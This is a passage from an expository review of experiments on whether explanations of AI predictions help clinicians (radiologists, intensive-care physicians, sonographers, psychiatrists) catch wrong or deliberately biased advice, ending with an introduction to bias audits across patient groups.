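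Researchers can't easily study how clinicians respond to wrong advice when errors are rare. If a system gives wrong advice once in 100 cases, about two thirds of readers who saw 40 cases would never see an error. A reader would need about 1,200 cases to see 12 errors, the number each radiologist saw in Dratsch's study.

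## Experiments that add explanations to predictions

If clinicians do better with an explained prediction than with no help, the prediction alone may account for all of the improvement. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare the explained prediction with the same prediction without an explanation. They also need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice, because an explanation that merely makes clinicians more likely to follow the system raises their accuracy when the system is right and lowers it when the system is wrong.

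### Explanations beside wrong advice

An experiment published in JAMA in 2023 met both requirements. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working well enough, and saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

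Each participant judged two cases without a model and six with one. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate standard model, and the other three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw a heatmap on the X-ray. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, which is common in old age.

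Participants working alone had an accuracy of 73.0%. The table shows how much accuracy changed with the models, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

All four changes from the baseline are statistically significant, but the effect of the heatmaps is the difference between the columns. With biased predictions, the heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures), but this effect was not significant, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. With the standard model, the heatmaps added 1.5 points, and the two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily account for the difference.

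The heatmaps clearly did not undo all the harm, but they may have undone part of it, since 7.2 points would be almost two thirds of the loss. The published conclusion that explanations "did not mitigate" the harm is therefore slightly stronger than the data support. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that predictions alone would help on balance if the model were biased for fewer than about 20% of patients, and predictions with explanations would help if it were biased for fewer than about 33%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but it rests entirely on two differences that could be due to chance.

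The result is discouraging because the researchers had ensured that a wrong prediction came with a visibly wrong explanation, which is the premise hardest to defend in practice. Even so, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect bone density with age, work out that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia, and then discount its score. Jabbour also thought the difficulty was in understanding what an explanation communicates.

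Explanations in words might be easier to use than a heatmap. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they picked. The researchers simulated machine-learning recommendations and made a third of them incorrect.

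Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed, or with rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The researchers also included a placebo explanation, stating only that the recommendations used patients' diagnostic codes, to test whether having any explanation makes a difference.

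| Explanation | Score after correct advice | Score after incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. Correct advice did not raise their scores significantly, whereas incorrect advice lowered them to 0.298 without an explanation and to 0.262 with the list of features. The significant difference was between incorrect advice with features and no advice; the two scores for incorrect advice did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore shows that the features did not protect clinicians from incorrect advice, but it does not show that they did harm, although Nicolson and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can make decisions worse.

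When the advice was incorrect, clinicians scored highest with the rules of thumb, but this difference was not significant either. If the difference is real, it might be because the rules contained medical knowledge that clinicians could compare with the recommendation. "Accuracy" here also means agreement with five specialists. Clinicians working alone scored well below 0.5, the score for a fair choice, so many of them may have disagreed with the specialists about antidepressants.

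### How far an explanation moves a decision

Even when nobody can say which treatment was correct, researchers can measure how much advice changes the decision. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw the doses that doctors had given in similar cases, the doses recommended by a system called the AI Clinician, or those recommendations with an explanation.

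Fluid doses after AI advice differed by 90 ml per hour from those of doctors who had only the patient's data, and by 85 ml per hour when the advice was explained. The difference in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the explanation. These figures count changes in either direction, so they probably include some ordinary variation between doctors. Among doctors who saw other doctors' doses, the difference in fluid doses was 70 ml per hour, which chance could explain.

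The doctors took 79 seconds per patient with bare AI advice and 83 with explained advice, the same as with no advice, so they can't have spent long on the explanations. They had little reason to spend longer, given what the explanations contained. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses by group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from this how her patient was typical of the group, but not why the system recommended that dose for the group. Some participants commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense as reasons for the recommendation.

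Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation was basic. They also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have had as much influence as any advice could. They cite an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards advice when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor. Since sepsis has no agreed best dose, their own experiment can't show whether a change of 90 ml per hour made treatment better or worse.

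Average changes in dose also hide disagreement among doctors. When the information on the screen pointed to a higher dose than doctors usually chose, their doses varied more, perhaps because some followed it and others did not. Their doses varied less when it pointed to a lower dose. This happened whether the screen showed colleagues' doses or AI advice.

Nicolson's team could measure accuracy because they knew the true ages of the foetuses in their ultrasound images. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images without help. They repeated the task at least a day later with the model's estimates, and again after at least another day with the estimates plus explanations in the form of prototype images and heatmaps. Their average error fell significantly with the estimates, from 23.5 days to 15.7. It fell to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this further change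 was not significant. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice might account for some of the final 1.4-day improvement.

When the explanations appeared, six participants improved by 0.2 to 7.1 days and four got worse by 0.4 to 4.6 days. A 95% interval for the average change, calculated from these ten changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm.

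Individual records suggest that when the explanations helped, they did so by making participants follow the model more closely. One participant's estimates fell within the model's suggested age range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and the participant's error fell by 7.1 days. For another, the share fell from 97% to 69% and the error rose by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought." The model's error averaged 9.4 days. Sonographers normally measure the foetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the model was much better at this task than they were, and almost anything that made them follow it more closely would have reduced their error.

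With explanations, appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% of images to 69.2%. This could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the explanations helped participants recognise the model's mistakes. Explanations did not significantly change trust either, and the small change was towards more distrust. One participant whose performance got slightly worse saw no need for explanations, because proof that the algorithm was accurate would be "as much explanation as I need."

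### What clinicians' ratings of explanations are worth

Hospitals and developers often ask clinicians whether an explanation was useful, because asking is easier than measuring how it affects decisions. In the sepsis experiment, trainee doctors rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 on average and senior doctors 2.0, but those who gave higher ratings did not follow explained advice more closely. Doctors' general attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its advice either. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations.

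The sonographers seemed better able to judge whether the explanations had helped them. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be those whose error fell. The correlation between their agreement with this statement and the change in their error was −0.74, which is negative because a fall in error is a negative change. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their experience and their views on AI, predicted who would benefit.

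Nagendran's team compared ratings with how close a doctor's dose was to the recommended one, so a doctor who would have chosen nearly that dose anyway counted as following the advice. Nicolson's team compared ratings with how each person's accuracy changed once explanations appeared, which is much closer to what a rating of usefulness is about. But their correlation comes from ten people, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 (weak) to about −0.9 (very strong).

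The sonographers also had a good model. If those who liked the explanations followed it more, their accuracy would have improved even if they could not tell its good estimates from its bad ones. With a poor model, they might have felt helped while getting worse. This is a guess about ten people, and among the sepsis doctors, ratings did not track how closely they followed advice.

In Jacobs's study, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful, but those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended treatment only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. Participants also rated incorrect recommendations almost as helpful as correct ones (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5).

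*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports that, in a study of 223 dermatologists, self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. This corresponds to a correlation of up to 0.49, so trust ratings partly predict reliance but leave most of its variation unexplained. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood a system's output. A hospital that surveyed its staff to choose between explanations could learn which one they would accept, but very little about which errors they would catch.

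### Results that favour explanations

The large experiment most favourable to explanations is a follow-up to the one in which radiologists rated AI advice as worse but followed it anyway. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed the diagnoses of 222 doctors who read chest X-rays with written advice. Some of the X-rays had an annotation marking where the abnormality was. Annotations improved the performance of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, a statistically significant gain. Radiologists' performance improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

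A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ, although the paper's title suggests that only the non-specialists benefited. The two figures, 5.7% and 3.4%, are not far apart. On the hardest case, annotations seemed to help radiologists a good deal too.

The annotations also differed from most explanations in this section because they marked the site of the disease, which a doctor could examine and judge for herself. The heatmaps in the JAMA experiment showed what had influenced a model, which is harder to check and interpret.

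All the advice in Gaube's follow-up was correct, so the experiment can't show what an annotation does when it marks a harmless shadow. Persuasion alone could produce the same result. The doctor from the previous section is right in 88% of cases after correct advice and 45% after incorrect advice. If an explanation made her somewhat more willing to follow any advice, those figures might become 90% and 40%.

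| Share of advice that is correct | Effect of the explanation on her accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | +2.0 points |
| 85% | about +1.0 points |
| 60% | −0.8 points |

She is no better at spotting errors in any of these rows. The explanation would appear most beneficial in an experiment with only correct advice and harmful in one with many planted errors.

The kind of explanation can also matter. In a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), local explanations, which concern the individual image, made radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than global explanations built on prototypes. This summary comes from Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, who add that the influence was largely unconscious. The comparison doesn't show whether either kind of explanation is better than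 a prediction alone. Greater receptiveness also has drawbacks as well as benefits, for the reason the table shows.

Kraft's team compared explained with unexplained model suggestions. Eight sleep-medicine practitioners marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked unaided, with a model's suggestions alone, or with a transparent version that also showed the model's confidence, its threshold for reporting an arousal, and the signals that had contributed. The suggestions were available either from the start or only as a check after the practitioner had finished scoring. When they served as a check, the practitioners' median performance on individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with unexplained suggestions.

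That is a large effect, but the study had eight participants. The transparent version also combined several kinds of information. The benefit may have come mostly from the confidence scores, which could direct practitioners to doubtful events, and little from the feature attributions. Transparent help and late checks both took more time, and most participants preferred help from the start. Even so, seven of the eight would adopt the system with few or no changes.

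### Explanations in conversational systems

Developers of conversational systems must decide how to lay out the explanations that clinicians can ask for. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, tested four layouts on 22 general practitioners. Each diagnosed 40 lung disease patients using a prototype that suggested a diagnosis and explained it on a separate page. The researchers also varied how often the suggested diagnosis was wrong.

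| Layout | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Mental load | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 s | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 s | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 s | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 s | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The layout significantly affected time, mental load and trust, but not accuracy. Accuracy had little room to vary, because each case had only three possible answers and participants got over 95% of diagnoses right under every layout. Participants always had an explanation available, so the experiment can't show whether having one made any difference.

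Participants trusted highlighted text the most, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it the least. Those who preferred it said it was the most familiar layout, the one chatbots already use. It had no measurable advantage in accuracy, so a developer aiming for trust would have chosen it for reasons unrelated to whether doctors diagnosed correctly.

The system's reliability influenced trust more than the layout did. Average trust was 4.66 out of 5 when the system was more reliable and 2.72 when it was less reliable. Doctors who could diagnose nearly all the cases correctly could presumably notice its mistakes. They also took longer when it was less reliable, especially with the decision tree, where the time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Perhaps the tree encouraged them to check each step, but it gave no measurable advantage in accuracy.

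Letting clinicians ask questions might help them find the information they need. Barbu and colleagues compared a chat assistant with a conventional dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease. Both offered the same feature attributions, counterfactuals and what-if calculations. The five participants, who had healthcare backgrounds, did not clearly prefer either. They found the chat easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see information about the patient alongside information about the model in general. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two.

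Five people are too few to show which interface leads to better decisions, but the assistant's design removes one cause of unfaithful explanations. Its language model identifies which calculation the user wants but doesn't receive the result, which the software displays in a fixed template. The chat therefore can't misreport a feature attribution, although the attribution itself may still mislead.

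### Why reviews look more favourable

Reviews of this research tend to be more positive than the experiments above. According to Kraft and colleagues, a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) found that clear, clinically relevant explanations often increase clinicians' trust, while ambiguous or very technical ones may reduce it. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 imaging studies that explicitly measured an effect on clinical decisions. They classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

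The findings differ partly because they concern different outcomes. Rosenbacke's finding is about trust, not decisions. Ud Din's review covers several outcomes, and its results become less favourable as the outcome moves from opinion towards safety.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
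| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Less acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Even the 68% for decisions is hard to interpret, because many studies don't test the prediction without an explanation, and even when they do, reviewers can credit the explanation with the prediction's effect. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects of explanations, although the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points. Elsewhere they note that the map added no significant improvement and that 31% of the changes it prompted were incorrect. Nicolson's experiment would also count as a success for explanations by this method, though the estimates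 alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement.

Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly measured whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and two of those found that the explanations did harm. In one, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time in an experiment that included deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer, and accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. A study of six clinicians had a mixed result because explanations raised their confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

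The reviewers' counts exclude the largest relevant experiment they found, because people had designed its explanations by hand. In that experiment, which involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. The exclusion is reasonable for a review of machine-generated explanations, but it removed some of the best evidence on whether explanations protect against wrong advice. Automatically generated explanations may well do no better than these carefully designed ones.

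Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Nicolson's experiment had the same number, and the effect of explanations in it could have been anything from a substantial benefit to a modest harm. If researchers and journals are more willing to publish a striking result from ten people than an unclear one, a count of positive studies will exaggerate the benefit. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. These eight include the neurosurgeons' study and the breast cancer study, and explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's output alone in either.

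These problems could account for much of the gap between the reviews and the single experiments, but they don't prove every positive result wrong. The imaging review also excludes predictions from patient records, where clinicians may understand the inputs better. The record-based experiments here give that idea little support, since neither Jacobs's features nor Nagendran's measurably improved decisions, though both used very simple explanations.

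### Where explanations seem to help

The evidence is strongest for explanations that direct a doctor with less specialist training to something she can inspect herself. It comes from the experiment with annotated X-rays, in which all the advice was correct. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with annotations in the wrong places before a hospital could rely on the result for safety.

Explanations that make clinicians compare possibilities look promising, and Ud Din and colleagues favour them over heatmaps. In one experiment, ten clinicians who received evidence both for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and better at matching their trust to the system's performance. In another, 16 clinicians who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both experiments are too small to be conclusive, and similar images did not help in Tschandl's skin lesion experiment, which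 had 302 participants.

The largest study in favour of this approach randomly assigned 118 participants to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals were better for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, so the study is weak evidence about what would improve a clinician's diagnosis.

Medical language probably makes explanations more acceptable to clinicians. In a study cited by Barbu and colleagues, 63 surgeons and physicians who prescribed blood products before operations rated explanations in a clinician-friendly format higher for acceptance, trust and usability than raw SHAP plots. Radiologists who read prostate scans complained that heatmaps marked the wrong places. In a separate study, seven radiologists scored such scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. That study measured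 decisions, but it was very small, and comparing different studies can't show that the kind of explanation made the difference.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. The sleep practitioners benefited more from transparent help when they had already scored the recording themselves. In the experiments on over-reliance, deciding first made people less receptive to both good and bad advice, so an explanation at that point might restore some of the benefit of good advice. Nobody has tested explanations given after an initial decision on enough clinicians to know.

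None of these findings firmly establishes that an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice. If the true benefit is as small as the 2.3 points in the JAMA experiment, a similar experiment would need about 4,300 clinicians, more than nine times as many as that one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is a rough estimate based on the JAMA experiment's confidence interval.

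## Simulated wards, eye tracking and think-aloud studies

Most of the experiments so far recorded what clinicians decided, but not how they decided it. A doctor who follows wrong advice despite an explanation may have misread the explanation, believed it or never looked at it, and her decision is the same in each case. Eye-tracking glasses can show where she looked, and in a think-aloud study she says what she is thinking as she works. A simulated ward adds a patient to examine and a colleague who may disagree. These methods give only indirect evidence of her reasoning. She can look at a chart without taking it in, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that having to talk can change how people approach a task.

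### A ward round with dangerous advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 intensive-care physicians who did a simulated ward round at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The room contained a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a screen for the AI's advice, and a researcher playing a nurse who could give only standard answers.

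The physician examined the patient, chose the next hour's doses of fluid and vasopressor, and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the recommended doses, and she could change her own. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically.

The researchers had written the advice themselves. For each physician, four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressor dramatically for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Four explanations accompanied each recommendation:

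- how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past cases that had supposedly influenced the system most in training

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice, which is plausible, but no senior doctor took part in that role. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped outright. Physicians asked for a senior opinion on 36% of the safe recommendations, so counting those requests too would raise the 29% to between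 36% and 65%.

Junior physicians asked for another opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%. The extra protection therefore depends on someone being free to answer, which a hospital can't assume at night.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had stopped the dangerous advice accepted it, and the other 36 participants kept their decisions. With so few participants, the true share who would give way could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, worried that overriding an AI system could have legal consequences or make their team distrust them. One thought overriding one would be harder for junior doctors.

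### Doses that moved anyway

A recommendation can still influence physicians who would stop it. After unsafe advice, their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Among the physicians with eye-tracking data, first doses differed from the group's average by 0.04, so a shift of 0.08 is large. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice, by 40 ml per hour compared with 80.

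The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This is compatible with the large shift in vasopressor doses, because unsafe recommendations were further from what physicians had planned. Suppose a physician plans a dose of 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way towards any advice. She would prescribe 0.11 if advised to give 0.15, and 0.18 if advised to give 0.50. She might reject 0.50 as dangerous and still prescribe almost twice what she had planned.

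The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these doses.

### Where the physicians looked

The eye-tracking equipment worked for only 19 of the 38 physicians. Festor and colleagues see no evidence that this biased the sample, but senior physicians made up 55% of all participants and 32% of those 19.

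Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant, and the researchers calculated that they had too few participants to detect one. Physicians also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. They probably recognised the danger by comparing the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen, which doesn't require an explanation.

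The explanations could not have exposed the error, because for each patient they were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment can't show how many unsafe recommendations physicians would have stopped without explanations. It does suggest that alarmed physicians don't automatically turn to the explanation to find out what went wrong, although the safety argument assumes they do.

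Participants rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how often they looked at it. The past cases got the lowest rating, 1.4, although participants looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen. These cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read than a chart, and that alone may explain the extra gaze.

### Why physicians caught so many errors

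The unsafe doses were extreme by design. Other doctors who tried out the cases for the team agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Nagendran and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice, so more physicians would probably accept a dose that was only moderately wrong.

Other conditions also favoured detection. The physicians had no time limit and took 5.4 minutes per patient on average. They had committed to a dose before seeing the advice, and the researchers had told them that the tool had been tested only on past data. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, and asking the physicians each time whether they would stop the advice may have made them suspicious. The experiment varied none of these conditions, so it can't show which ones mattered. Committing first can't be enough by itself, since it did not protect Tschandl's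 participants.

Physicians also stopped about 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, physicians would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones, so 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. A recommendation counted as safe if its dose was not extreme, even if another dose would have been better. If the system's doses are better than the physicians' own, almost three in ten patients would miss the benefit. Otherwise, physicians would lose little more than time by stopping them.

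### Clinicians who negotiate

The Imperial physicians had to say whether they would stop a recommendation or let it run. When Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 US intensive-care clinicians to think aloud, many wanted to do something in between. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the clinicians chose treatments for four real sepsis patients from a database, one without AI and three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the model disagreed with what clinicians usually did. They identified four patterns of behaviour:

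| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It influenced none of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it when uncertain and otherwise decided alone |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

One clinician who negotiated agreed with starting a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another had already decided to give fluid and was glad to let the AI suggest the amount. Even among the clinicians who negotiated, the advice did not influence 18 of 36 decisions. Seniority did not appear to explain how clinicians used the advice, and both of those who relied on it were senior physicians.

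The clinicians saw the advice alone, with a feature attribution, and with a ranking of five alternative treatments. They rated it 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the attribution than alone, but did not follow it noticeably more often. Everyone saw the three forms in the same order, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher rating.

One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low urea nitrogen, a blood test result, would favour fluid over a vasopressor. Nobody knows whether the advice was wrong, so the case is not clear support for the safety argument. The attribution also covered only the patient's grouping, like the explanation in the earlier sepsis vignettes, so it couldn't have explained why the low result would favour fluid.

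Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, for instance from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One would do these tests if the AI disagreed. The Imperial physicians did not look back at the patient for more information, but their patient was a mannequin they had already examined, so they could learn little more from it.

### What accept-or-reject scores miss

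Suppose a clinician plans to give 500 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, and the system recommends 250 ml and a low dose of vasopressor. She gives 250 ml and decides to start the vasopressor in two hours if blood pressure hasn't risen. A study that scores only full acceptance would record a rejection, although the advice halved the fluid dose. The weight of advice is 1 for the fluid and 0 for the vasopressor, so averaging them to 0.5 would misrepresent both decisions. If she does start the vasopressor later, the study may have stopped recording by then.

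The AI's advice may have influenced clinicians in the 2023 study in ways that such a score would not capture. They chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and in 33% when they didn't. With the advice, their agreement with the treatment that most senior participants had chosen without AI fell from 63% to 50%. Of the 36 decisions with AI that departed from that choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. The advice may therefore have moved clinicians away from the usual treatment without bringing them to the recommended one, but these differences were not statistically significant.

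Scoring partial acceptance as rejection can hide harm as well as benefit. If a clinician follows only the dangerous half of a recommendation, the study will record her as rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore want measures that capture partial and delayed acceptance.

Where guidelines exist, researchers can score each part of a plan against them. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) did this with nine primary care physicians, who often took up only some of an AI's suggestions. Their plans met 50.5% of the guideline recommendations before they saw the AI's advice and 70.0% afterwards. Physicians rarely made harmful changes, adding an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropping a required diagnostic test in 3.5%. Sepsis guidelines leave too much about dosing to the clinician's judgement for researchers to score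 doses this way.

### Information that changes a plan

A system can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat each piece of information on the screen as a separate cue and study how it affects a clinician's thinking. They first observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases, three of them with AI-generated cues. The cues included risk scores, unusual features of the patient, and how often earlier clinicians had chosen a treatment for similar patients.

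The team found eleven patterns of influence, such as considering an alternative, second-guessing a plan and resolving a contradiction. In one case, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Listing an option may be enough to make clinicians consider it, even if the option is harmful.

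In another case, the display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease as unusual. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked further, concluded that the problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluid, although the model's data pointed towards giving less. An accept-or-reject score would count this as ignoring the AI, even though the flag had prompted the physicians to check.

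One cue listed the features that the patient shared with similar cases. It was the cue most like an ordinary feature attribution, and it had no observed influence on any physician. Physicians paid more attention to what was unusual. This could help designers, but the study did not measure whether any decision was better, and only five or six physicians saw each display for a given case.

It is also unclear how often AI advice makes clinicians think harder. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), only seven of the 158 participants who left written comments said it had done so. Five of the seven had seen a plain treatment recommendation, and the paper suggests that more detailed displays may have drawn attention away from the patient.

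Active checking doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using a system with interactive explanations. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively to challenge the system, while juniors used the system to structure their analysis. Confidence rose across the group, but diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same.

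### Why the simulated ward looks safer than the vignettes

The Imperial physicians stopped most unsafe advice, but wrong suggestions misled many participants in the vignette studies, including most of the radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment. The realistic setting may have helped the physicians, though another simulation suggests that realism alone doesn't protect clinicians from bad advice.

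In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, physicians saw an AI's diagnostic suggestions during the consultation. The suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched it. In a comparison group, physicians never saw the AI's suggestions, but their first diagnosis still matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Many of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened without the AI, and the 16.5-point difference between the groups could be due to chance.

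The kind of error probably explains much of the contrast. A wrong diagnosis can fit a patient's symptoms well enough for a doctor to reach it unaided, while an extreme dose stands out to anyone who prescribes the drug every day. Festor's team also asked whether physicians would stop the advice, whereas most vignette studies measured whether it changed their answers. The Imperial simulation looks less reassuring by the second measure, because physicians changed their vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

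The findings on explanations are compatible. In the same group's earlier vignette study of sepsis dosing, explanations had little effect on how much doses shifted. In the simulated ward, physicians did not clearly look at explanations more when the advice was dangerous. To separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the errors, researchers would have to give the same advice on paper and in a simulated ward, with doses ranging from slightly to grossly wrong.

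## Audits of performance across patient groups

Errors that mainly affect one group of patients are harder to spot than an extreme dose, because each one looks like an ordinary mistake and a doctor rarely sees enough similar patients to notice a pattern. Researchers look for these patterns by auditing a model on the records of thousands of past patients.

### How data on a group can fail

The best-known reason a model performs worse for one patient group is that its developers had too few patients from that group. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* that the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. A model trained almost entirely on images of light skin has few examples from which to learn how the rash looks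 on darker skin.

More patients don't help if their labels are wrong. A label often records what the health system did for a patient, which can differ from how ill the patient was. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) uses the term label bias for a prediction target that is a biased substitute for the one developers want. Suppose doctors overlook a lung disease more often in Black patients. The medical records will describe some ill patients as healthy, and a model that reproduces the records perfectly will overlook the same patients. Auditors who check the model against those records will count these errors as correct predictions.

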